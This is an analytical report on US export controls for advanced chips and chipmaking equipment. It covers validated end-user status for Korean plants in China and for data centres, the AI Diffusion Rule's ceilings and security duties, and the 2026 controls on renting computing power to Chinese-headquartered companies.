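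The practical disagreement is therefore about what a factory needs to keep going. An industry expert whom Kwon Seo-ah interviewed for *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민* (2026) said the Korean plants make many chips, though not the most advanced ones, and must keep upgrading their equipment to lower costs. If that is right, a licence that covers only maintenance of existing machines lets a plant run while it slowly becomes uncompetitive. BIS may accept that outcome or even intend it, because a plant that improves its technology adds to advanced chipmaking capacity in China, whoever owns it.

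### Annual approvals and 2027

Since the start of 2026, Samsung and SK hynix have relied on annual US approvals to bring equipment into their Chinese plants. As of 9 December 2026, the US government had reportedly not issued the approvals for 2027, according to Kwon.

On 8 December the House Armed Services Committee published the text of the annual defence bill, which includes the MATCH Act. The act would bring allies' controls on chip-making equipment, including the immersion lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML, up to the American level. It would exempt existing plants if the companies that own and operate them have their headquarters and ultimate parents outside China and other countries of concern. Samsung and SK hynix would benefit from the exemption, but they would still need their annual approvals.

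### Did the programme detect misuse?

The public record contains very little evidence of validated companies diverting goods. Aviza lost its status after filing for bankruptcy, SMIC asked to leave, and BIS removed the Korean-owned plants without alleging any misconduct. A defender of the programme could argue that the vetting worked, since the companies had much to lose and BIS had chosen those with good histories.

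However, a programme with weak checks could produce the same record. In 2008 Commerce described three layers of oversight to GAO. Every six months, officials would review each company using public information, the company's own reports and intelligence. Once shipments had begun, they would also compare data from customs filings and American exporters. Depending on the results, the committee could choose to order an on-site review, the only layer that would let officials see the equipment in person.

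Outsiders cannot tell how well any of this worked. Commerce would not let GAO publish how many checks it had made in China even on ordinary licensed shipments, saying that violators could learn where it was looking. The published list shows what each validated company may receive, but Commerce keeps confidential the letters that set the company's detailed conditions, which may limit the kind of chips a factory can make or require it to screen its customers.

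Detection is also harder for some goods. Chip-making machines are large and few, so an inspector with a list can find them. Carbon fibre gets used up, so its recipient has to account for it on paper, and transducers are small enough to move easily. The Wisconsin Project's examples were mostly harder-to-detect goods like these. The public record doesn't confirm the project's fears, but it gives little reason to dismiss them.

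### What the status was worth to an investor

In 2008 two validated companies told GAO that the status helped them plan for the long term by removing some of the uncertainty of waiting for licences. Validated status had no end date, while an individual licence generally lasted two years at that time.

The broad status that Samsung and SK hynix received in 2023 lasted little longer than one of those licences. The companies had about four months' notice of its end, more than the three Chinese firms received in 2024 but very little for a business that plans factories years ahead. BIS withdrew the status because its policy had changed, so better compliance would not have protected them. A validated company cannot control who wins an American election, or whether the next administration will regard its factory as an allied business or as part of China's chip industry.

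SK hynix has since had trouble expanding its Dalian plant under the new arrangement. It applied for licences to equip the plant for higher production and argued that the revenue would help pay for new memory-chip factories in New York, but US officials held up the approval (AsiaOne, *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions*, 2026). The delay is consistent with what BIS had said in August 2025 about expansion. In early December 2026 SK hynix's American subsidiary, Solidigm, gave up its option to lease land for the New York project, a planned investment of $45 billion. Ma's *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, presents this as proof that American controls defeat their own purpose. Neither company goes that far. Both say only that they are still considering options and have confirmed no specific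 plans.

Leaving China would not be easy either. The expert Kwon interviewed warned that a company would struggle to get a fair price for a stake in a Chinese plant while American restrictions apply. SK hynix has said it has no plan to sell its stake in a packaging business in Chongqing.

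## Validated status for data centres

BIS opened validated status to data centres in October 2024, while Samsung and SK hynix still had broad permission to equip their Chinese factories. The new version excluded China but covered countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, to which American suppliers had needed a licence to send AI chips since 2023. Three months later, in the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS split the status into two kinds and limited the computing power allowed under each, but it never enforced the rule.

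### Why BIS extended the status

BIS gave its reasons in the Federal Register (2024), arguing that AI could widen access to healthcare and education but that adversaries could use the same chips for weapons development, military planning or mass surveillance. It concluded that some data centres in countries subject to the licence requirement could be secure enough to receive the chips, if their operators accepted certain conditions.

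The new status was also practical because a large data centre takes many deliveries from several suppliers, each of which would otherwise need its own licence. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains that the status allowed BIS to replace those licences with one demanding review of the operator at the start.

Alan Estevez, who ran BIS at the time, promised that officials would "rigorously vet" applicants. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that BIS said the new form of VEU had more barriers to entry than the General VEU. BIS expected the rule to lead to ten applications, so it evidently had a small group of operators in mind.

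### How the October 2024 version worked

BIS kept most of the existing procedure for applications and decisions. The main differences were in what an approval covered.

| | General VEU | Data Center VEU (October 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible destinations | China and India | Any destination where AI chips needed a licence, except Country Group D:5 |
| Eligible items | Items listed by code for each company | Items that needed a licence and were necessary for a data centre |
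| Place of use | The company's own facility, or one under its effective control | The company's own facility |
| Transfers by the company within the country | As BIS authorises | Only to another of its own approved sites |

BIS tied eligibility to the licence requirement instead of listing eligible countries, so eligibility would change whenever the requirement did. In October 2024, an operator in the United Arab Emirates could apply, but one in Malaysia or Brazil could not and had no reason to, because suppliers could generally send AI chips there without a licence.

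Eligible items included anything on the Commerce Control List that a data centre needed and that required a licence for the destination. Besides chips and servers, this could cover some networking and encryption equipment. BIS excluded the "600 series", a group of military items, in addition to the items excluded under the General VEU. BIS stated in its approval letter which items the operator could receive.

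Approval was still site by site. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2024) explained that a shipment had to match the items, name and address in the holder's published entry.

Within a country, a holder of validated status could use it to move equipment only between its own approved data centres. Suppose an operator had approved data centres in Abu Dhabi and Dubai, and a third in Sharjah that BIS had not approved. It could move servers between Abu Dhabi and Dubai, but not to Sharjah. Nor could it use the status to sell them to a neighbouring company, even if that company had its own approval. Sending the servers to the operator's own data centre in Saudi Arabia would be a reexport, which needed specific authorisation from BIS.

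An operator's approval also depended on its government. The committee would consider whether the host country had assured the United States that the technology would be used safely and securely, and BIS told interested companies that their governments would have to approach the Commerce and State departments to give these assurances. A well-run company could therefore fail to qualify because of its government. The requirement makes sense after BIS's earlier dispute with China over inspections, but it made each approval partly a matter of diplomacy, so an operator could not use the committee's 30-day deadline to predict how long approval would take.

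A successful applicant took on security duties and had to report to BIS twice a year. The regulation set no general limit on how many chips the operator could receive, but BIS could tailor the conditions in an approval letter to the risks, for instance by capping the computing power that the operator could provide to customers of concern. Unless these conditions prevented it, a validated operator could in principle build a cluster of chips as large as any in the United States.

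### What the AI Diffusion Rule added

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, formally titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, on 15 January 2025. Its earlier controls had dealt with the danger that even small numbers of chips could help military users in certain countries. With the new rule, BIS also addressed large quantities of chips. Developers needed very large clusters to train the most advanced models, so BIS wanted to control where anyone could build them.

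BIS therefore required a licence to export AI chips to any country, then eased the requirement depending on where the buyer was. Companies from the United States and 18 close partners could generally receive chips in any of those places without a licence if they certified that they would meet certain conditions. The partners were Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and 11 other European countries. BIS left its strict rules for D:5 and Macau unchanged. Everywhere else, it allowed a limited amount of computing power through exceptions and ordinary licences, and much more for companies with validated status.

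BIS replaced the single Data Center VEU with two forms:

- **Universal VEU:** open to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States or a partner country. One authorisation would let the holder build data centres anywhere except D:5 and Macau.
- **National VEU:** open, "with certain limitations", to companies from anywhere except D:5 and Macau. As a law firm's summary on JD Supra explains, it let the holder receive chips in a specific country.

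The summary describes the National form as being for companies from outside the partner group. Those companies needed it most, but BIS's own description of who could apply was broader. A new company could also qualify, because *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, BIS's guidelines for both forms, accepted a credible plan for meeting security standards instead of a track record.

BIS also clarified that the company that owned the chips had to submit the application, and that if another company operated them, both needed validated status. An investment fund that bought servers and hired a cloud company to run them could not rely on the cloud company's approval alone.

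### The ratios for Universal holders

BIS accepted that American developers might need large clusters abroad and have to store their models there to serve foreign customers well. The Universal VEU would let them expand without a new application for each country. A holder had to notify BIS 180 days before the first shipment to a new data centre, so that BIS could add the location to the published list. Until the location was listed, the holder could show suppliers its authorisation letter.

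The holder could list a corporate address instead of the physical address of the new site. That might conceal the location of a sensitive building, but it would make the list less useful to a supplier checking where its servers were going.

In return, the holder had to keep most of its computing power in the United States and partner countries. BIS would add up the TPP of all the chips at or above the 3A090.a threshold that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. Three limits applied to that total:

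- No more than 25% could be outside the United States and the partner countries.
- No more than 7% could be in any single country outside that group.
- A company with its headquarters in the United States could have no more than 50% outside the United States.

For example, an American cloud company that owns 100,000 H100s might want to place some of them in Japan, India and Brazil. Because the chips are all the same, each country's share of the company's TPP equals its share of the chips.

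| Location | H100s | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 60,000 | 60% |
| Japan | 25,000 | 25% |
| India | 8,000 | 8% |
| Brazil | 7,000 | 7% |

The company would have 40% of its computing power abroad, which is within the 50% limit. Japan is a partner country, so only India and Brazil count towards the 25% limit, and together they have 15%. Brazil is exactly at the limit for a single country, and India is 1,000 chips over it.

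The obvious solution is to put those 1,000 chips in Japan or the United States instead. But the company could also keep all 8,000 in India and buy about 14,300 more for its American sites:

**8,000 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 114,300**

Because the limits were percentages, the more a company built at home, the more it could build abroad. This favoured companies that were already large. A company with a million H100s could put 70,000 of them in India, while one with 10,000 could put only 700 there, which might not be enough to justify a data centre.

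The percentages also set no absolute limit on the size of a foreign cluster. A company with five million H100s could have placed 350,000 in a single country outside the partner group. BIS seems to have trusted Universal holders with large clusters as long as most of their computing power stayed in places it considered safe.

### The ceilings for National holders

BIS capped each National holder's installed TPP in each country. The cap rose every quarter until 2027. BIS intended the cap to stay about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it believed developers would need to train the most advanced models.

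Dividing each ceiling by 15,832, the TPP of an H100, gives a rough number of chips:

| Period | Ceiling per company per country (TPP) | Approximate H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949,500,000 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 |
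| 2026, second quarter | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

Every TPP ceiling is an exact multiple of 15,825, which is very close to the H100's score, so BIS probably chose the numbers of chips first and then converted them into TPP. The White House used much the same rate for another limit in the rule. It equated 26.9 million TPP with about 1,700 advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

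For example, an operator with National status and 90,000 H100s in the United Arab Emirates at the end of 2025 could install about 10,000 more there before reaching its ceiling, and another 20,000 in the following quarter. The new quarter's ceiling of 120,000 included the chips already installed. If 2,000 chips failed, they would no longer count toward the ceiling and the operator could replace them. If it bought newer chips with twice the H100's TPP, each one would count as two H100s.

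An Indian operator would have the same ceiling in India, and a separate ceiling in the Emirates if it also won approval there.

Several National holders could operate in one country, each with its own full ceiling. BIS therefore limited each company's holdings but not the total that a country could host through validated operators. For example, two approved companies in Abu Dhabi could together own twice what BIS would allow one of them.

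The ceilings look generous beside what a company in India or the Gulf could obtain without the status:

| Route | Limit | Approximate H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Licence exception for small quantities | 26,900,000 TPP a year for each buyer | 1,700 a year |
| Ordinary licences | 790,000,000 TPP for each country, for the whole period from 2025 to 2027 | 50,000, shared by all buyers |
| National VEU | 5,064,000,000 TPP for each company in each country by 2027 | 320,000 |

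BIS could double the country's allocation for ordinary licences if its government gave suitable security assurances. A single National holder could still eventually have more than three times as much computing power as all the buyers using the doubled allocation combined, and its chips would not count against that allocation. BIS set the default allocation low to encourage companies to accept the security conditions of validated status.

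Publishing the ceilings three years ahead helped operators plan, but it made the policy depend on a forecast. If leading clusters grew faster than BIS expected, National holders would fall further behind than BIS intended, and if the clusters grew more slowly, the ceilings might hardly restrict anyone. BIS did not set figures for the years after 2027, so an operator deciding whether to build a data centre would have to guess what it could install a few years after opening.

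### How the AI Diffusion Rule ended

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, although BIS delayed three paragraphs of the Data Center VEU guidelines until January 2026. The rule drew protests from industry and American partners and allies. The National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* notes that chip companies led the public campaign, but companies with data-centre projects in countries such as Malaysia, Brazil and India also lobbied to have the rule rescinded. They objected to its limits on computing power in those countries and its restrictions on how they could use the data centres.

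On 13 May, two days before the deadline, Commerce announced in a press release that it would rescind and replace the rule. The press release could not by itself change the text of the regulations. The law firm Pillsbury reports that in November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of GAO to determine whether the press release was a rule, which could bring it under the law that lets Congress review agencies' rules.

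Meanwhile the government's systems and regulations still provided for the new forms of validated status. In January 2025 *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025), a notice about the government's electronic filing system, announced two codes for exporters to declare shipments under them, C76 for Universal holders and C77 for National holders. In July 2026 the eCFR, the continuously updated online version of federal regulations, still listed the Data Center VEU guidelines under part 748.

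Morrison Foerster says it was unclear after May 2025 which parts of the rule remained valid. BIS tried to resolve some of this on 31 May 2026, when, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, it reminded exporters that they still needed a licence to supply AI chips to Chinese-owned companies abroad. Miller & Chevalier reports that BIS held that the informal rescission had left the earlier regulations in place.

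Operators in India or Brazil had little reason left to seek National status, because BIS was not enforcing the worldwide licence requirement that would have made it useful. Operators in the Gulf still had a reason to want validated status, because the 2023 licence requirement covered their countries, but it was unclear which version they should apply for. The published regulations described the National VEU, while BIS's position on the earlier rules implied a return to the Data Center VEU of October 2024.

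BIS's published list does not show that the agency ever approved a data-centre operator under either version. In May 2026, 19 months after the first data-centre rule, the companies on the list were all in India or in China, where the data-centre form was never available. The list included no site in the Gulf and no American cloud company with a worldwide authorisation. An operator could have held an approval letter that BIS had not yet added to the list.

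### Whether the Data Center VEU still exists

On 19 November 2026 BIS formally rescinded the worldwide licence requirement and "other regulatory changes" made by the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster says that BIS removed "most of" the rule but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. BIS's January 2025 changes included the Universal and National VEUs, with their ratios and ceilings, so the rescission appears to end them.

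The status of the October 2024 version is less certain, because BIS created it earlier, in a separate rule. BIS may have restored the 2024 text by undoing the 2025 changes, or it may have deleted the data-centre form altogether through its amendments to part 748.

Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investor newsletter article, writes that BIS removed "the Data Center VEU framework" from section 748.15. He also writes that BIS erased the "cap structure", which would be compatible with a return to the October 2024 version. Neither his account nor BIS's summary of the rule establishes whether that version survived. The amended text of section 748.15 decides the question, and a supplier would need to check it before shipping anything under the status.

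Whether BIS restored or deleted the 2024 text matters most to non-US operators with data centres in the five countries that BIS added to the licence requirement in November. If BIS restored it, a Malaysian company's data centre in Johor became eligible the same day its suppliers began to need licences. The company could then apply for one approval covering all its suppliers. It would still have to comply with BIS's end-use restrictions, which now cover renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese-owned companies. If BIS deleted the text, the suppliers will generally have to apply for individual licences. American operators in the same countries have less at stake because of their conditional exemption.

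## What operators must prove and keep reporting

An operator that wanted data-centre status had to tell BIS who owned it and whom it served, meet security standards modelled on those for US government systems, and account for its chips every six months. *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* lists what belongs in an application. BIS extended the supplement to data centres in October 2024 and amended it in January 2025. Most of the security duties are in Supplement No. 10, which BIS added in January 2025 for Universal and National holders.

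In October 2024, BIS planned to write conditions for each operator into its approval letter. One example it gave in the Federal Register was barring anyone who worked for a company or country of concern. In Supplement No. 10, it instead published one set of conditions in advance. It promised not to add more when granting a Universal application, but it could require more of a National applicant if the location seemed risky. BIS rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, so some or all of these duties may no longer be in the regulations.

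### What the applicant disclosed

A General VEU applicant already had to describe its owners, sites, intended items and record-keeping. BIS asked a data-centre applicant for much more:

- the controlled equipment it needed, and why;
- its dealings with governments and armed forces in D:5 and Macau, and with companies on the Entity List or the Military End-User List, another BIS list of restricted parties;
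- the physical and network security at each site, and the rules on which employees could enter or log in;
- its network design and service providers;
- its plans for cybersecurity, logging, staff security, incidents, suppliers and export-control training;
- a "technology control plan" showing how much computing power each type of use would need;
- from National applicants, a list of current and potential customers, and a way to verify that the chips had not left the country.

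Officials could use the technology control plan to judge whether a request was plausible, although BIS did not ask for a delivery schedule or a single projected number of chips. If a company expected its customers to need 500 chips but requested 5,000, officials would presumably ask about the difference.

The customer list addressed the risk that a validated operator would serve a user whom BIS would have refused. In October 2024 every applicant had to supply a list, unless the law prevented it. From January 2025 only National applicants had to, so an American cloud company did not have to name its customers. An operator can support a list of current customers with contracts and billing records, but officials have little to check a list of potential customers against, because it is closer to a sales forecast.

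Ownership matters because a shareholder or lender may be able to put pressure on an operator. In Supplement No. 10, the Bureau of Industry and Security required holders to report stakes and loans from any company headquartered in D:5 or Macau, and from anyone on the Entity List or the main US sanctions list. It exempted small investments in companies whose shares trade mainly in the United States or a partner country. The limit was 1% or $1 million, whichever was lower. For an operator worth $2 billion, that meant $1 million, or 0.05%. Private companies had to report every such stake.

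A share register and loan agreements would be the obvious evidence, and officials could compare them with company filings and intelligence. But a listed company often does not know who owns the shares held in a broker's name, so it could report honestly and still miss a stake.

The company also had to show that it was free of ownership, control or influence linked to D:5 or Macau. BIS borrowed the test from the rules for American contractors that hold classified information. It added other factors, including the company's finances, its managers' connections and any record of unauthorised technology transfer. BIS did not say what percentage stake would disqualify an applicant, so a company with a small Chinese investor could not tell in advance whether it would pass.

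BIS was stricter about military and military-intelligence users, as the EAR define them, and allowed no ties to them, including joint research. The ban covered parents, subsidiaries and employees in their professional roles. A company can produce the contracts it has signed, but it can hardly prove that nobody in its corporate group is working with an army laboratory. Officials would have to rely on the company's declaration and their own intelligence.

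### Security at the data centre

The operator had to meet the requirements of FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US government's programme for approving cloud services. These requirements draw on NIST 800-53, a catalogue of security measures. BIS added nine more measures from the same catalogue, including a test in which people try to break into the building.

BIS also set rules for buildings. Server areas could not have windows, and the operator needed either guards patrolling around the clock or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. Parts of a US Defense Department standard for rooms that hold secret intelligence applied too. The operator also needed procedures to prevent anyone, presumably including a creditor or the host government, from seizing the chips.

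BIS did not specify what would count as proof for most duties. The main exception was the annual attestation of the security standards, which had to come from a FedRAMP-recognised assessor that had already certified a cloud provider at the High level. The other evidence in the table is what an operator could reasonably offer.

| Duty | Risk | Possible evidence | Could an auditor or official check it? |
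|---|---|---|---|
| Secure buildings and systems | Theft, break-ins and hacking | Annual attestation by an assessor | Yes, by testing them |
| Tamper detection | Someone alters a chip or server | Seals, alarms and hardware records | Yes, by examining the machines |
| Staff screening | An employee steals data or lets someone in | Vetting files and access lists | Partly, as job histories abroad can be hard to confirm |
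| Supplier limits | Hidden access through equipment | Equipment inventory and purchase records | Yes for installed equipment, less easily for its components |
| Secure shipping | Theft on the way | Custody records and a count on arrival | Yes, by comparing the supplier's and operator's records |
| Safe disposal | Old chips reach an unauthorised user | Serial numbers and destruction records | Only by trusting the records or watching the destruction |

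The public could check almost none of this, because the operator would give the attestation and records to BIS and had no duty to publish them.

The staff rules covered anyone who could enter the data centre without an escort. The operator had to exclude people who had worked for a government, army or intelligence service in D:5 or Macau, or for a party on the Entity List or a sanctions list. BIS set no time limit, so a short government job 20 years earlier would count. People who had worked for private companies from those places could still qualify but needed extra vetting for continuing ties. The operator also needed a programme to detect threats from its own staff.

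The rules on suppliers were less clear. In Supplement No. 8, BIS asked for a plan to "limit" certain equipment of Chinese origin. In Supplement No. 10, it required the holder to show that it had "eliminated" its dependence on AI chips and advanced networking equipment from companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. The same requirement covered equipment and services that the US Federal Communications Commission lists as security risks. BIS gave no guidance on what counts as dependence, so an operator with one old Chinese switch might argue that it did not depend on that switch.

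BIS gave holders until 15 January 2026 to comply with the building and system standards, the AI-specific cybersecurity rules, and the staff rules. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls these the "baseline security obligations" in *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The shipping, disposal, ownership and supplier rules were due earlier, in May 2025. BIS announced before either deadline that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, so none of these duties ever applied in practice, and there is no public evidence of how they would have worked.

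### Limits on models and uses

Some duties concerned what ran on the chips. BIS was especially concerned about model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. In January 2025 it created a control-list entry, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The entry excluded models whose weights were public and closed models weaker than the best public one.

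A validated operator had to keep controlled weights on machines that no other organisation used. It also had to cap how fast data could leave through every connection to them. If someone could extract the weights within six months at the permitted rate, the operator could offer access only through a narrow interface, such as one for sending the model questions. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so for weights that take up one terabyte the dividing line would be:

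**1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 15,800,000 seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes per second**

A home internet connection is usually many times faster than that, so most useful connections would have needed the narrow interface. An inspector would need access to the operator's network settings and logs to confirm the limit.

Holders also needed BIS's permission to train a 4E091 model outside the United States and the partner countries, or to rent out chips for such training to a company from outside those countries. BIS allowed fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) that used up to 25% of the original training operations. It did not restrict customers who only used a finished model.

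According to Morrison Foerster, BIS abolished entry 4E091 in November 2026. Even if Supplement No. 10 survived, its rules on weights and training would not apply to any category of model.

The operator also had to ensure that nobody used its equipment for censorship, unlawful surveillance or abusive collection of genetic data. It could offer its acceptable-use policy and usage logs as evidence, but these might not show what a customer was doing. For example, the operator would have trouble telling an airport's database of faces from one that belonged to a secret police force.

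### Reports, notices and inspections

After approval, the operator had most of the continuing duties. The supplier needed the same certification, shipment notices and records as under the General VEU, but a reexporter had to report to BIS twice a year instead of once. The table shows the duties under the January 2025 version.

| Who | What | When |
|---|---|---|
| Reexporter | Report on each customer, destination and item, with quantities and values | 15 January and 15 July |
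| Operator | Inventory and delivery dates; National holders also list customers | 15 January and 15 July |
| Operator | Count of chips across the whole corporate group | 1 February and 1 August |
| Operator | Report of theft, loss or tampering in transit | Within 30 days |
| Operator | Notice that it has failed to meet a requirement | No set deadline |
| Operator | Notice of a material change, such as a new owner | Promptly |
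| Universal holder | Notice before moving chips between countries | 60 days ahead |

The October 2024 version also required operators to describe in their half-yearly reports how they were using their computing power and what each customer did with it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped both requirements three months later. This saved operators some work and protected their customers' confidentiality, but BIS lost a regular chance to notice that a customer's use had changed.

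The February and August count was broader, covering chips that the operator, its parents and its subsidiaries had bought, moved, installed, lost, damaged or resold. This could help BIS notice chips moving quietly from a validated company to its sister company.

However, one part of the count has a drafting problem. BIS asked for the chips installed in all destinations "except" D:5, Macau and countries that are *not* partners. Read literally, this covers only partner countries and leaves out the places where National holders were most likely to operate. BIS probably meant the reverse. A separate total covered all destinations outside D:5 and Macau, but would not necessarily show which building held which chips.

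Operators had 30 days to report chips that disappeared in transit to them, but BIS set no deadline for reporting a hacker in their systems. Officials could ask for a deadline in the incident plan that operators had to include in their applications.

Holders had to keep their records for five years and cooperate with BIS audits of their records or facilities. An inspector could count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the inventory, which is the most direct way to check whether the chips are where they should be. But, as with the General VEU, BIS did not commit to any number of visits. If an operator broke the rules, BIS could withdraw its status in one country or worldwide, refuse it licences and seek other penalties under US law. An operator could also lose its status through no fault of its own if its government or the United States ended the arrangement between them.

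### A worked application

A hypothetical cloud company in Riyadh illustrates how the duties would have fitted together in 2025 if BIS had enforced them. The company rents computing power to Saudi businesses and wants 4,000 H100s, in 500 servers of eight chips each. A reseller in Dubai will supply the servers. The cloud company will own and run them itself, in a hall leased from a colocation company that provides the building, power, cooling and guards. The order is more than twice what one buyer could receive in a year under the licence exception for small quantities.

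The company applies for National status because it owns the chips. The landlord does not need its own status, since it does not operate them. But the company cannot itself vouch for the landlord's guards, so it has to name the landlord in its application and get written assurances from it.

The lease could be an obstacle because BIS required a data-centre operator to use its chips at its "own facility", and a rented hall might not count. In January 2025 BIS kept that wording but acknowledged that one company may own a data centre and another the chips inside it, which suggests it did not object to leasing. The company would be wise to give the hall's address in its application and make sure that the approval letter includes it.

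The company discloses a 0.5% stake held by a Chinese investment fund. The exception for small investments does not apply because the company's shares do not trade in a partner country. It lists its current customers and the businesses it is negotiating with. It also has to explain how it would know if a server left Saudi Arabia.

For that, BIS suggested measuring how quickly a machine replies to a nearby secure server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes 3 milliseconds, the machine can be no more than 300 kilometres away:

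**3 ÷ 2 × 200 = 300**

A fast enough reply to a trusted server in Riyadh would place the machine inside Saudi Arabia. The test locates whichever machine answered, so the company also needs a way to prove that the right machine did. A slow reply would not prove that anyone had moved the machine, because network congestion also causes delays.

Getting the hall ready depends heavily on the landlord. The company can vet its own engineers, but the landlord's electricians must also pass the screening or have an escort inside. One of them used to work for a ministry in Lebanon, which was in Country Group D:5 when BIS wrote the rule, so he will always need an escort. The assessor must test the landlord's doors, cameras and guards. The building's network may also contain Chinese equipment that the company did not choose. The company has agreed to let in American inspectors, but its promise does not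 bind the landlord, so it needs a lease that gives them access.

The limits on training would hardly affect this company. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 4,000 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, so the entire data centre would take about two years to reach the threshold for a 4E091 model. But BIS restricted training "in whole or in part", so the limits would still apply if a customer did part of its training there and the rest elsewhere. The company could not detect such a split from its own machines alone.

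The reseller obtains the company's certification and agrees on when it will send the shipment notices. Because the servers go from Dubai to Riyadh, the sale is a reexport and can use the company's status. If the reseller had bought the servers for stock before it had this customer, the earlier delivery to Dubai would have needed its own authorisation. A sale from stock already in Riyadh would have been an in-country transfer, which the status did not cover between two different companies.

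Suppose 500 servers leave Dubai in May and 498 arrive. Supplement No. 10 makes the company responsible for security in transit, so it must report the loss within 30 days. If it does not, BIS could still notice the loss, because the reseller must report by 15 July that it sent 500 servers, and the company's inventory should show 498. Officials have to compare the reports in the same unit, since one may count servers and the other chips. They would see no discrepancy if the company falsely listed all 500.

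A theft from the hall would be harder to notice, because officials would have no supplier's report to compare with the company's. A server stolen on 2 July could still appear in the July inventory, which covers the period up to 30 June. The separate chip count due on 1 August has to include losses, so an honest count should reveal the theft about a month after it happened. The company should tell BIS sooner if the theft means it has failed to meet a security requirement. If it stays silent and files a false count, BIS would have to learn of the theft from an inspection, the landlord or its own intelligence.

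## Who counts as the end user when computing power is rented

BIS vets the party that holds the chips, but that party may rent them to a customer in another country that BIS would have refused. For example, a cloud company in Riyadh could account for all 4,000 of its H100s while a company in Shenzhen logged in every night to train a model on them. An inspector who counted the chips would know that nobody had moved them, but would not find out who was using them.

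A lot of computing power reaches China through rental. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October 2026 that overseas data centres could supply about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). In response, BIS began asking in 2023 who owned the company receiving the chips, and in November 2026 it began asking who that company's customers were.

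### The cloud opinions of 2009 and 2014

BIS's controls apply to items, meaning goods, software and technology. A customer who rents a computer sends data to it and gets results back, while the computer stays where it is. The 2009 and 2014 opinions that left cloud computing outside the EAR fit this approach.

The law firm Wiley describes similar opinions about software in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A company could let foreigners use a program hosted on an American server without making an export, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

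These opinions made sense when the main worry was that someone might carry off a machine or copy a program. They fit badly with a policy of limiting how much computing power Chinese companies can use, because a company can do the same calculations on a rented H100 as on one it owns.

The 2026 rule limits what operators can rent out and to whom, without openly abandoning the opinions. BIS still does not treat renting as an export in itself, but it requires a licence to ship or transfer the chips when the parties know that a data centre will use them to serve certain customers.

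### The headquarters test

In November 2023, BIS introduced its licence requirement for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. BIS first placed the requirement in section 744.23, among its controls on end uses, then moved it to section 742.6 in the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS later stopped enforcing that rule, and after May 2025 companies asked whether the requirement had lapsed with the rest of it, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). BIS said in its guidance of 31 May 2026 that it had not. The requirement covered the chips in 3A090.a and 3A090.b, the corresponding computers in 4A090, and the related ".z" items.

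Some data centres had apparently received chips without the required licence in the meantime. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* notes that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require them to stop using, storing, servicing or disposing of those chips. Such an operator could keep running, but only for as long as BIS tolerated it.

The headquarters test still applied only to the company that received the hardware. A supplier needed a licence to sell 800 H100s to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Osaka. If the subsidiary instead rented 800 H100s from a Japanese company, the test applied to the Japanese company, which passed because its headquarters were in Japan.

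### What section 744.24 covers

In the new section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addresses customers who rent computing power. A supplier now needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. The rule covers "direct or indirect access" to that computing power, and BIS reviews licence applications case by case.

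As elsewhere in the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a server maker can have knowledge without having seen a signed lease. If its customer has advertised capacity to Chinese AI companies and cannot name any other tenants, the server maker would be unwise to ship without asking more questions. Morrison Foerster notes that liability depends on what the supplier knew at the time of the transaction, so a supplier that checked properly should not be liable merely because the operator later found a Chinese customer.

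The control covers the same main categories of chips and computers as the headquarters test, along with related software and technology, but leaves out high-bandwidth memory sold separately. Suppliers cannot use the *de minimis* rule, which normally exempts a foreign-made product from the EAR if its controlled American content is below a set share. A few American chips built into a large foreign system therefore remain within section 744.24.

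### The threshold in chips

A data centre provides a significant amount of computing power when it gives access to more than 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP). An operator exceeds that limit with 758 H100 chips, or with 95 servers of eight H100s each.

Fewer of the newer chips are enough. Nvidia's B200 performs about 4,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, without sparsity, which gives it a TPP of about 36,000:

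**12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333.3**

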